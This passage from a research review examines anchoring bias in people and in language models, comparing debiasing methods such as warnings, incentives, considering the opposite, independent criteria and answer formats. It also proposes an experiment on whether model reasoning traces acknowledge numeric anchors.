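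A model's admission that the anchor influenced it would also be hard to interpret. Models are trained on a lot of writing about anchoring, including the finding that most people deny it, so "the number may have influenced me" could be general knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that what models say about themselves describes other models about as well as it describes them. A model's statement that it is prone to anchoring may therefore be true without being based on any access to its own processing.

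### A test that would settle the question

Separate studies already contain the parts of a decisive experiment. Jhang compared anchors with an unanchored baseline and stated that some of the numbers came from a random generator. A decisive test also needs many runs of each prompt and a coding scheme that records separately whether a rationale mentions the anchor and whether it credits the anchor with influencing the answer. The questions should be neither too familiar nor wholly invented, because in Bose's experiment the model showed no anchoring on familiar facts, and on invented quantities it could fairly have answered that it had no other information to use.

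Suppose researchers ask a model how many public benches there are in Vienna, and its answers without an anchor vary around 3,000. One prompt begins with a remark that a random-number generator produced 800, and another with a remark that it produced 8,000. In the control prompt, the generator produces a string of letters, so that all three prompts contain a similarly odd remark. The researchers leave out a comparison question because it would force the model to discuss the number. They run each prompt 200 times and can read the model's full traces.

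In this invented example, the median estimates are 2,400 after the low number, 3,000 in the control and 4,200 after the high number. The anchoring index is (4,200 − 2,400) ÷ (8,000 − 800), or 0.25. The table sorts the 200 traces from the high prompt by what the model did with the 8,000.

| Use of the number in the trace | Runs | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 90 | 4,100 |
| Repeats it without using it | 20 | 4,100 |
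| Dismisses it as irrelevant | 50 | 3,900 |
| Checks the estimate against it | 20 | 4,900 |
| Credits it with moving the estimate | 20 | 6,000 |

A search for the number would find it in 110 of the 200 traces, or 55%. Counting dismissals, checks and credits but not bare repetition, as Arcuschin and colleagues do, gives 45%, which is above their 30% limit, so the anchor would not qualify as an unverbalized bias. Counting only credits gives 10%. The researchers should publish the whole table, because any of these figures could be reported as the share of traces that "acknowledge" the anchor.

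The medians suggest that the anchor moved even the runs in which the model dismissed it, since their median was 3,900 and the control's was 3,000. But the researchers sorted these runs after seeing what the model wrote, and the model may tend to dismiss the anchor when it would have given a high estimate anyway. Comparing the full distributions is safer. Suppose 50 of the 200 control estimates are above 4,000, compared with 110 of the 200 after the high number. The anchor must then have pushed at least 60 runs past 4,000. The model credits the anchor in only 20 traces, so the anchor moved at least 40 of those 60 runs without being credited.

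Chance could account for part of that gap. With 200 runs of each prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 21 to 39 percentage points. Even at the lower end, the anchor changed the answer in 42 runs, about twice the number in which the rationale cited it. The experiment would still have to repeat this for several dozen questions, because hundreds of runs of one question give little evidence about others.

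The coders, whether people or a model, should not know which prompt produced a trace. They should also code the control traces for mentions of 800 and 8,000. If 8,000 turns up in 5% of traces from a prompt that never contained it, about that share of the mentions in the table could be coincidence.

The researchers can then question the model in separate copies of each finished conversation, so that one question doesn't affect the answer to another. In one copy, they ask how it reached its estimate, without mentioning the number. In another, they ask what it would have answered if the generator had produced letters. If the model answers "about 4,100" after an estimate of 4,200, that answer implies a shift of 100, while the control runs show a typical shift of 1,200.

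The prompt's wording also needs testing, because a single wording could give a misleading figure. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, asked models to predict the answer they would give if they had an input that the researchers had withheld. Some prompts included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the input would add nothing. On one set of questions, removing that remark raised the median share of predicted changes from 10.3% to 32.0%. The models still mostly underestimated how often their answers would actually change, so the main finding held.

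As a further control, the researchers could give a different model the prompt and the estimate of 4,200 and ask it how far the anchor moved the estimate. If its guesses are as accurate as the first model's reports, the first model may also be guessing rather than drawing on any special knowledge of its own case.

Researchers should fix all these choices before the runs begin. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) generated 2,430 versions of one test of anchoring in models by combining nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the number, questions and rules for outliers. Coding the rationales adds more choices, and in the bench example the coding rule alone can change the answer from 10% to 55%.

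### Comparison with people's influence ratings

Models that leave the anchor out of their traces resemble the estate agents who, in one study, listed the considerations behind a valuation and mostly left out the listing price. They are less like the 79% and 86% of students who marked "no effect" in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, because those students were answering a question that named the number. The models were not asked about the anchor, so omitting it does not amount to denying that it had an effect.

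Influence ratings are comparable to asking the model directly afterwards whether the number affected its estimate. Blandfort and colleagues' question falls between this and an open request for reasons, since it suggested that something had tried to influence the model but did not say what. A fair comparison would ask both people and models an open question about their reasons, then ask them to rate how far the number changed their estimate.

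The control prompt matters for the ratings too. In the pain study by Lewinson and Katz, about one person in six said that a wheel of letters had influenced their rating. If models' responses report influence from a random string of letters at a similar rate, a researcher should subtract that rate from the rate reported for the number before treating the reports as evidence that the models detected it.

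## What reduces anchoring in people

People who notice that a number has influenced their estimate can try to correct it, but they need more than awareness to succeed. In 1994, Wilson and Brekke set out conditions for removing an unwanted influence from a judgment, and Wilson and colleagues apply these conditions to anchoring. The person must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to change it.

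The size of an anchor's effect is probably the hardest part to know. Suppose a student would have guessed 200 physicians without an anchor, but guesses 500 after seeing the number 1,930. If she thinks the number raised her guess by only about 100, she will lower her answer to 400, which is still far too high. Another student, who would have guessed 200 with or without the anchor, might also subtract 100 to be safe and end up too low, at 100.

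*Overcoming Bias*, a blog post, quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of experiments in which researchers alerted people to other possible biases. People sometimes corrected fully, sometimes too little or too much, and sometimes not at all. Overcorrection was common when researchers had made people think about a trait, such as kindness, before they judged a stranger. This normally leads people to rate the stranger as kinder, but those who realised why kindness was on their minds often rated the stranger lower than they otherwise would have. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people correct less for numbers because they don't expect an unrelated number to affect them.

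### A prize for accuracy

Wilson and colleagues tested whether motivation alone helps by offering a class of psychology students a dinner for two for the most accurate answer to one question. For some students, that question was how many physicians were in the phone book, and for the others it was a later question about how many varieties of rice the world grows. Before estimating the number of physicians, half the students compared it with an identification number. The analysis covered the 58 students who said they knew little about the subject.

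The anchor raised estimates considerably (*r* = 0.45), and a prize for accurate estimates about physicians did not detectably reduce its effect. Students competing for that prize gave higher estimates whether or not they had seen an anchor, perhaps because they thought longer and decided their first guess was too low. An experiment this small could have missed a moderate reduction in anchoring, but at about the same time Chapman and Johnson also found no reduction from payment.

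The prize did affect what students believed about themselves. They rated the anchor's influence on the same nine-point scale as before, where 5 means no effect. When the prize was for the rice question, the average rating was 5.75 for themselves and 5.33 for other people. When it was for the physicians question, the average was 5.18 for themselves and 5.63 for other people. Students with a reason to be accurate thought they had resisted the anchor better than others, but their estimates show no sign that they had.

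In the same experiment, only 5 of the 22 anchored students (23%) said the number had no effect, compared with 79% in the earlier physicians experiment. Wilson and colleagues speculate that students took the offer of a prize as a sign that people often get such questions wrong. The comparison question may also have contributed to the difference, since all 22 students had answered it, while most students in the earlier experiment had not.

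The other 17 disagreed about how the number had affected their estimates. If all of them had circled 6 or higher, the average rating would have been at least 5.77, which is above the average in either prize group. At least some must therefore have thought that the anchor lowered their estimate. If the anchor had actually raised their estimate, trying to correct for its influence would have made their answer worse.

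### Seven warnings

Wilson and colleagues then warned students about anchoring directly. They analysed 408 students who knew little about the number of local physicians. One group saw no anchor, and another answered the comparison question without a warning. Seven more groups answered it and also read that a number in a person's head can influence later answers, with a request not to let this happen. The warnings differed in content and timing:

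1. Before the anchor, with no mention of the direction of the effect.
2. Before the anchor, with the false claim that large numbers lower estimates.
3. Before the anchor, with the correct information that large numbers raise estimates.
4. Before the anchor, with the correct direction and a specific warning about the identification number.
5. The same specific warning, after students had copied the number down.
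6. The same specific warning, after the comparison question.
7. The same specific warning, after students had given an estimate, with a chance to change it.

All eight anchored groups gave reliably higher estimates than the group without an anchor, whose average estimate was 219 physicians. The anchored groups did not differ reliably from one another in pairwise comparisons. However, each had only about 45 students and estimates varied widely, so a modest effect of a warning could have gone undetected.

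The warnings seem to have had some effect. The three groups that learned the correct direction before the comparison question averaged 487, 539 and 501, compared with 641 for the group that read the false claim. A test of this contrast found a reliable difference. But even the lowest average was more than twice the estimate of students who saw no number.

Students who received the warning last had already given estimates averaging 745. After the warning they reliably lowered their estimates, but not to the level of the group without an anchor. They knew about the bias and its direction and had a chance to correct it, but nobody had told them its size. Some may have lowered their answers only because the researchers seemed to want them to, though Wilson and colleagues think this is unlikely because the answers were anonymous.

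The warnings changed students' ratings of how much anchors influence other people more than their ratings of how much they were influenced themselves. The average rating for themselves was 5.23 and did not vary reliably with the warning. The average rating for other people ranged from 4.92 after the false warning to about 6 in the two groups warned last. Wilson and colleagues conclude that students accepted that people are susceptible to anchors, but mostly did not think that they themselves were.

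The averages may make the students seem more dismissive than they were. The sample sizes in the paper's statistical tests suggest that only about 150 of the 367 anchored students who rated themselves circled 5. Many of the others must have reported that the number lowered their estimate, or the average would be higher than 5.23. The ratings from students who revised their answers are also hard to interpret, because a student who had just corrected for the anchor could honestly say that it no longer had any effect.

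The students who circled 5 estimated 365 on average, still reliably above 219. As in the earlier experiments, this suggests that some of them were wrong, but it doesn't show how many.

### Incentives when people know which way to adjust

Simmons and colleagues argue that prizes for accuracy may fail to reduce anchoring because people don't know which way to adjust. In one of their experiments, 179 students estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after considering 1,200 miles. When the researchers asked whether the distance was greater or less than 1,200 miles, as in most anchoring experiments, only 27% of students thought their estimate was too close to the anchor. When the researchers told students which side of the anchor the answer was on, 51% did.

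Another 249 students, some of whom had a chance to win $100, answered ten questions. The anchoring index averaged 0.51 when students had to decide for themselves which side of the anchor the answer was on, and 0.32 when the researchers told them. The prize lowered the index on all ten questions when students were told the side, but had no reliable effect when they weren't.

The fall from 0.51 to 0.32 does not by itself show that students resisted the anchor better, because telling them that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles rules out every lower answer and should improve their estimates anyway. The further reduction from the prize is more interesting, because a prize gives them no information about rivers.

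People can sometimes work out for themselves which way to adjust if an anchor is absurd. Simmons and colleagues asked 127 students questions such as when the television show *Seinfeld* first aired (1989), using either a plausible anchor (1995) or an implausible one (2005). The students then revised their answers for a chance to win a gift certificate. They moved further away from the implausible anchors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation of the revisions. With plausible anchors, they moved very slightly back towards the anchor, though this could be chance. A smaller experiment, which paid some students for accuracy from the start, found a similar pattern.

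This explanation does not fully fit the dinner-prize experiment. The average estimates there were well below the anchor, so most students probably thought the true number of physicians was lower than 1,930. A prize should then have lowered their estimates further, but it was associated with higher ones. With so few students, this is only weak evidence against Simmons and colleagues' explanation.

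People can also know which side of the anchor the answer is on without knowing which way the anchor biased their guess. Someone who is sure that *Seinfeld* began before 2005 can decide her first guess was too late without suspecting that 2005 influenced it. An incentive could therefore reduce anchoring in a person who would sincerely deny having been anchored.

### Stakes of a month's income

Perhaps a dinner or a small chance of $100 is too little to make people think hard. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger rewards with 1,236 students in Nairobi, about half of whom answered anchoring questions. A computer used each student's phone number and year of birth to produce an anchor of about 20 or about 80. The students first said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was more or less than the anchor,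 and then estimated it.

In the paid part of the experiment, students could earn a bonus if their answer was within two of the correct number. In some sessions the bonus was 130 shillings ($1.30), and in others it was 13,000 ($130), slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

With the small bonus, each extra point in the anchor raised estimates by 0.49 points, an anchoring index of 0.49 calculated from the means. With the large bonus, it raised them by about 0.51 points. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error also allows for the large bonus having lowered the effect to about 0.35. Students took the large bonus seriously, spending 24% longer on each anchoring question, but the extra time did not detectably help them.

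The researchers had asked 68 economists and students to predict the results. Across all the biases in the study, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25% over the small one. Their predictions for anchoring were among the least accurate.

Enke and colleagues regard the result as evidence against the theory that people stop adjusting when more thought isn't worth the effort. At the least, it is hard to attribute anchoring to laziness if a month's income does not reduce it. But thinking longer about Jupiter is little use to someone who has no idea how far away it is. The students also did not learn which side of the anchor the answer was on, so the result is compatible with Simmons and colleagues' explanation.

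### Arguing against the anchor

According to the selective accessibility account, an anchor works by bringing supporting facts to mind. If so, thinking of contrary facts should weaken its effect. Chapman and Johnson tested this by asking people to compare the last two digits of their social security number with the percentage chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election. The anchor had no significant effect on people who then listed a reason that contradicted it. It still affected people who listed a reason that agreed with it, or no reason.

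Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method, known as considering the opposite, on 60 German mechanics and car dealers. An experimenter brought in a dented ten-year-old Opel and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, and asked whether this was too high or too low. He also told half the experts that a friend thought the figure was too low (if he had said 2,800) or too high (if he had said 5,000), and asked them for reasons against the figure. All the experts then estimated the car's value.

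| Customer's figure | Mean estimate without counter-arguments | Mean estimate with counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

The anchoring index calculated from these means fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The reduction was statistically significant (*p* < 0.04), but its size is uncertain because each group had only 15 experts.

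The friend's opinion complicates this result because it was a second piece of evidence about the car, and it always pointed away from the customer's figure. Some experts may have changed their estimates because two people disagreed about the price, not because they had listed arguments. Among experts who heard the high figure, those who gave more arguments tended to give lower estimates. This is some evidence that the arguments mattered, but the correlation was only marginally significant. An expert who already thought the car was worth little would also find it easier to criticise a high price.

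The second experiment involved no friend and used anchors that the researchers described as random. In it, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election, after anchors of 20% or 80%. Some first listed three arguments that the events would happen, some listed three that they would not, and some listed none. The table gives the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the mean for each question.

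| Anchor | No arguments | Arguments that it would happen | Arguments that it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |
| Gap | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Listing arguments moved the estimates in the expected direction but did not reliably change the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors. The arguments therefore seem to add a separate influence without removing the anchor's. When a person sees 80% and argues against the event, the anchor pushes the estimate up and the arguments push it down, and the two may not cancel exactly. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates (−0.26) than those who saw 20% and argued for it (0.12). With about ten students in each group, this difference could be chance, but it suggests that considering the opposite can overcorrect.

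Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer argue that the method is easier than estimating and subtracting the bias, because people need to want an accurate answer and suspect an influence, but don't need to know its direction or size. The second experiment suggests that they overstate how easy it is. The arguments have an effect of their own, so using the method well requires knowing how much contrary evidence is enough. They acknowledge that the method can make an accurate judgment worse when someone wrongly suspects an influence.

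### Expertise, education and training

The car experts were also influenced by the anchor despite their experience. All had worked in the trade for more than five years and had the car in front of them, yet without counter-arguments the customer's figure moved their estimates by more than 1,000 marks. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer point out that expertise should protect people if it includes knowing the exact answer. This helps to explain why knowledge of the United Nations protected students in Wilson and colleagues' quiz-show experiment, but experience did not protect mechanics, who still had to estimate what an old Opel was worth.

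General education might also help, by improving people's reasoning. For *It's education, not gender*, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017) asked 188 adults in Mannheim how much they would want to be paid for ten minutes of simple office work. The instructions illustrated the payment rule with amounts of either 0.40 to 0.70 euros or 4 to 7 euros. People asked for 4.45 euros on average after the low examples and 8.01 euros after the high ones. People with a university degree asked for amounts that were on average 7.46 euros away from the examples, compared with 2.67 euros for everyone else. Beblo and colleagues conclude that education reduces anchoring.

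Distance from the anchor is a poor measure of anchoring. Suppose that, whatever the examples were, a graduate would ask for 10 euros and a non-graduate for 3. Neither is anchored, but the graduate's demand is further from both sets of examples. Graduates usually earn more, so they may have asked for more regardless of the examples. A better test would compare how far the high and low examples moved each group's demands.

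Beblo and colleagues also report that earlier research on ability is mixed. Neither university entrance test scores nor a short test of whether people override intuitive wrong answers predicted anchoring. A more extensive test of cognitive ability did predict it in a 2010 replication of the social security experiment. People with above-average scores were influenced less by their digits, but they were still influenced.

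Wilson and colleagues gave students what amounted to a very short lesson by warning them about anchoring, and it had little effect. Considering the opposite seems a better skill to teach, but the car experts had not learned to use it, since the customer told them which figure to question and asked for arguments against it. To use it at work without such a prompt, a mechanic would have to recognise that a price might influence the estimate and then remember to argue against it. A training course should therefore test people later on new problems that don't mention anchoring, because doing well immediately after a lesson may show only that they remember what the teacher wanted.

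### Reducing the effect without noticing it

To correct an estimate by feel, people must notice the anchor's influence, or at least believe a warning about it, and then guess the size of that influence. Considering the opposite requires similar awareness if people have to decide for themselves when to do it, but someone else can prompt them. The mechanics had no reason to think they were in a psychology experiment, and they could answer the customer's question without any insight into their own thinking.

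Other methods don't require people to notice the anchor's influence. Someone who knows how many countries belong to the United Nations can recall the figure whatever number they have just seen. An incentive can also help someone who knows which side of the anchor the answer is on, because they only have to decide that their first guess was too close to the anchor.

To reduce anchoring, an employer could require valuers to write down two reasons why the asking price might be wrong before they give an estimate. If this worked, their valuations would depend less on the asking price, even if every valuer still sincerely said that it had never influenced them.

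## What debiasing instructions achieve in models

In Lou and Sun's forecasting experiment, telling GPT-4o to ignore a staff forecast did not reduce the forecast's effect on its answers to a question about the temperature in Ottawa. Every prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and some added a staff forecast of 60°F or 76°F. The model's mean answers after the two forecasts were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 degrees apart with it, though they would have been about the same if the model had ignored the forecast. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 15.9 degrees.

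### Four instructions and two forecasts

Lou and Sun tested four instructions on the 12 questions with staff forecasts, where anchoring had been strongest. They asked the models to reason step by step, to state their principles before answering, to ignore the forecast, or to reflect on their reasoning and correct it. The table shows the gap between mean answers to the Ottawa question and, for all 12 questions, the average gap as a share of the gap between the forecasts.

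| Instruction | Ottawa gap, GPT-4 (°F) | Ottawa gap, GPT-4o (°F) | Average share, GPT-4 | Average share, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 15.3 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 15.0 | 15.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 15.5 | 14.8 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the forecast | 13.9 | 15.6 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 15.0 | 14.9 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

No instruction lowered either average by more than about 0.01, and three of them raised GPT-4o's by 0.07 to 0.11.

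The wording of the "ignore" prompt may have weakened it. It still told the model to base its guess on the information provided, which included the forecast. It also attributed the forecast to an "expert", although the original hint named only "Tom from PTF" (PTF is the game), and this could have made the number seem more credible. The prompt also asked for principles, so the principles-only prompt is a fairer comparison than the original one, but the averages for the two are similar.

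Telling the models to ignore the forecast clearly helped both on one question, where the forecasts were 1,700 apart. The gap between GPT-4o's answers fell from 575 to 268, and GPT-4's fell from 1,141 to 703. GPT-4's gap also shrank on a few other questions, but GPT-4o's grew on nine of the 12.

All these forecasts were informative anchors, so a model with no better evidence could reasonably follow them. But once a user tells the model to ignore a forecast, any remaining gap is a failure to follow the instruction, however good the forecast is. The results don't show whether the same instruction would work better on an irrelevant number, which a model has less reason to use.

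### Showing both forecasts

Lou and Sun also put both forecasts in the same prompt. GPT-4's mean answer for Ottawa was then 68.5 degrees, compared with 68 when the prompt included no forecast. With step-by-step reasoning and only one forecast, the mean was about 61 or 76, depending on which forecast the prompt included.

The forecasts are eight degrees above and below 68, so if their effects were equal, they would cancel out and leave the answer at 68. On eight of the 12 questions, GPT-4's unanchored answer fell between the forecasts, and showing it both brought its answer close to the unanchored one. On the other four, its answers stayed far from the unanchored ones. On one of these, for example, GPT-4 answered 6 with no forecast, an average of 9.0 with one forecast and 11.7 with the other, and 10 with both, so the forecasts evidently still affected its answers.

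GPT-4 may have been choosing the middle figure in the prompt rather than averaging. On the question with forecasts 1,700 apart, its mean answer was 3,078 both when it saw no forecast and when it saw two. The midpoint between its answers when it saw each forecast alone was about 3,216.

To use this method deliberately, someone would need a second number on the other side of the unanchored answer, at about the right distance. This number is hard to choose without roughly knowing the unanchored answer.

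### Setting independent criteria

Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the SynAnchors questions. Some methods simply added to the conversation by asking the model to think cautiously, supplying a background fact, or giving it another turn to rethink its answer. For a question about how many pieces of plastic packaging British homes throw away, the background fact was that the UK has about 27.8 million households.

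Other methods did not change the prompt. In one, the researchers trained the models further on their own unbiased conversations. In another, called DoLa, they changed how the models choose each token by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer.

The last method, Anti-DP, resembles considering the opposite, but the model sets its own standards instead of arguing against the anchor. The researchers asked it to identify independent criteria for the answer, consider how it would judge the quantity without a reference value, and then answer again. It had up to 128 tokens for these thoughts. The table gives the share of questions counted as anchored with each method.

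| Method | Llama, comparison questions | Llama, unrelated numbers | Qwen, comparison questions | Qwen, unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think cautiously | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Further training | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| DoLa, low layers | 36.7% | 38.9% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
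| DoLa, high layers | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Independent criteria | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Setting criteria halved the share of comparison questions that anchored Llama and lowered Qwen's share by about nine percentage points. The criteria themselves seem to have helped, because simply asking Qwen to rethink its answer increased anchoring. With unrelated numbers, however, setting criteria raised the share in both models, from 14 of 40 questions to 20 for Qwen. Across both kinds of question, Llama's share fell from 34.7% to 24.7%, while Qwen's barely changed (40.0% and 40.8%).

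Part of the rise with unrelated numbers may be noise. The measure for those questions increases when a model's answers vary more between runs, and a model that writes out criteria first has more ways to reach different answers. The request to look beyond the "initial reference value" may also draw the model's attention to a count of socks that it would otherwise have ignored.

The background fact did the most harm, more than doubling Llama's share with unrelated numbers. A fact such as the number of households helps work out an answer, but it also adds another number to the prompt that could act as an anchor.

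The figures for further training probably understate its effect. Huang and colleagues combined the original results for the questions used in training with new results for the rest, so part of each percentage could not change. Training still lowered the percentage for unrelated numbers in both models.

### Warnings about an earlier score

None of those methods explicitly told the model to disregard the anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested a direct warning on GPT-4.1, which scored one summary from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained no earlier score, while others described the summary as a revision and gave an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The warning told the model to disregard earlier scores and revision details. A separate instruction asked it to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring.

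| Instruction | Mean without earlier score | Mean with earlier score | Change | Change per extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The researchers conclude that neither instruction reduced the bias, because the added information still lowered the score by at least as much as it did without them. That is correct for the added information as a whole, but the last column is closer to an anchoring index because it compares prompts that differ only in the earlier score. By that measure, the warning almost eliminated the effect, and step-by-step analysis nearly doubled it.

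With the warning, GPT-4.1 seems to have stopped using the value of the earlier score, but it still gave lower marks when the prompt included an earlier score. Perhaps the word "revision" suggested that the work had been flawed. The experiment covers one summary and one model, so the contrast may not hold for others.

The researchers also tested the warning on labels instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 had to say whether marketing messages complied with a set of rules, and the anchor was an earlier label. For 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label, which lowered the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% without the warning. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. For 222 other messages, the anchor was a real mistake by an earlier classifier. The warning was only partly successful here, as the model corrected 29.7% of the mistakes when it did not see the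 old label and 22.5% when it did.

### Thinking budgets

Step-by-step prompts produce fairly short reasoning, so models might need to think for longer to avoid bias. Kraishan tested this in October 2026 with seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The 30 questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and covered six biases, with five questions on anchoring. Each model answered every version of each question ten times at each setting.

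The models chose from seven or 11 numbered options, with or without an anchor in the prompt. Kraishan scored the shift as a share of the scale:

score = direction × (mean option with anchor − mean option without) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The direction is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means movement towards the anchor. If the mean choice on an 11-option scale rises from 5.0 to 6.6 after a high anchor, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16. The average anchoring score was 0.163. All seven models had positive scores, from 0.11 for the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning.

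Kraishan tried to vary the amount of thinking by requesting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. According to the logs, the limits often had little effect on how much the models wrote. The table gives the mean number of reasoning tokens per answer.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
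| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

DeepSeek-R1 and this version of Qwen3 cannot switch reasoning off, so Kraishan excluded their results at a limit of 0 and used related non-reasoning models for comparison. GPT-5.1 effectively had only two settings, on and off. Recording only the requested limits would have made those two settings look like four different amounts of reasoning.

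Kraishan therefore compared the biases with the number of tokens the models had actually used. No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. In Claude, which had the clearest range of reasoning lengths, the size of the bias grew by only 0.003 with each doubling of tokens. These trends combine all six biases, most of which ran in the opposite direction from the usual human one. The separate test for anchoring also found no reliable trend, but it used only five questions.

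### Restating the numbers

For the anchoring questions, Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The mean score fell on all five questions and in five of the seven models, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect and less than a sixth of one option on an 11-option scale.

The reduction was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). With only five questions, a result can be inconclusive even if all five go the same way. If the instruction had no effect and each question were equally likely to go either way, that would happen with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

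Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompts without an anchor did not include the instruction to restate numbers. If restating numbers changes a model's choices for reasons unrelated to the anchor, the anchoring score would include that change. Kraishan describes the method as needing few resources and worth testing, which seems fair. However, the reply can't show whether the model would have mentioned the anchor unprompted.

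### Why reasoning looked more helpful on SynAnchors

On the SynAnchors questions, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were anchored on the smallest shares of questions overall. Kraishan's study compared different things, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these.

Huang and colleagues compared models that differed in size, developer and training as well as in whether they reasoned. Many of the non-reasoning models were far smaller and probably knew fewer of the facts. Kraishan isolated reasoning better by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models within each family and, for Claude and GPT-5.1, switching reasoning on or off in the same model. Across all six biases, the reasoning models scored slightly higher, by 0.031, which could be chance. Only a sixth of the questions concerned anchoring.

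The questions also differed in how reasoning could help. A model can use extra tokens to recall how much water an avocado tree needs, and so rely less on the number in the question. Kraishan's questions asked for judgments about managerial scenarios, where there may be no such fact to recall. SynAnchors also includes plainly unrelated numbers, which a model might dismiss after brief reasoning, whereas Kraishan's anchors were part of a comparison the model had to make.

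Reasoning could therefore reduce anchoring when it produces better evidence, but do little when the model has only the anchor and a vague impression. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the SynAnchors questions with reasoning on and off, and separately recording whether it recalled the answer.

### Asking for several estimates

Another approach is to change the form of the answer. In his November 2026 study, Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and took the weighted average. In an example from another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. In a separate call, the model had given a single answer of 2%.

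With random anchors, the new format reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang had not planned formal tests of these two changes. He had planned one for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it showed no reliable change.

The results may be opposite because having to come up with four more numbers affects models differently, though the study did not test this. Some of the extra numbers will probably be further from the anchor if the model would otherwise copy it, but a model that knows the answer may take one of them from the prompt. Suppose the true value is 1,000 and the anchors are 1,500 and 667. A model that answers 1,000 both times has an index of 0. If it includes the anchor it was shown among its five estimates each time, with a weight of 0.1, its averages might be 1,050 and 967. The index would then be ln(1,050 ÷ 967) ÷ ln 2.25, or about 0.10.

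The model generates each of the five numbers after reading those before it, so they are not independent guesses either. In a later experiment on probability problems without anchors, Jhang found that asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for estimates alone. On the same set of estimates, using those weights instead of a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights had evidently changed the estimates themselves.

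Changing the answer format can also reduce anchoring while making answers worse. In a pilot with four questions per condition, GPT-4o mini's weighted estimates moved by 3.3 percentage points between high and low anchors when it answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 13. But the 0-to-13 scale increased the average error by about seven percentage points in a larger test of four other models on problems without anchors.

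### Ignoring information and withholding it

Telling a model to ignore an anchor leaves the number in the prompt and adds more text about it. The alternative is to delete the number before the model reads the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using race and gender instead of numerical anchors.

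Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 answered 65 yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions of each question stated the person's race and gender, and a blind version left them out. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" measured how strongly the model favoured "yes". The table shows how far this difference was, on average, from its value in the blind version.

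| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted copy, with the original still in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave without the information. Yet some of the instructions reduced the average differences between demographic groups. With the redacted copy, those differences were no longer statistically detectable, although the individual answers were still far from those given without the information.

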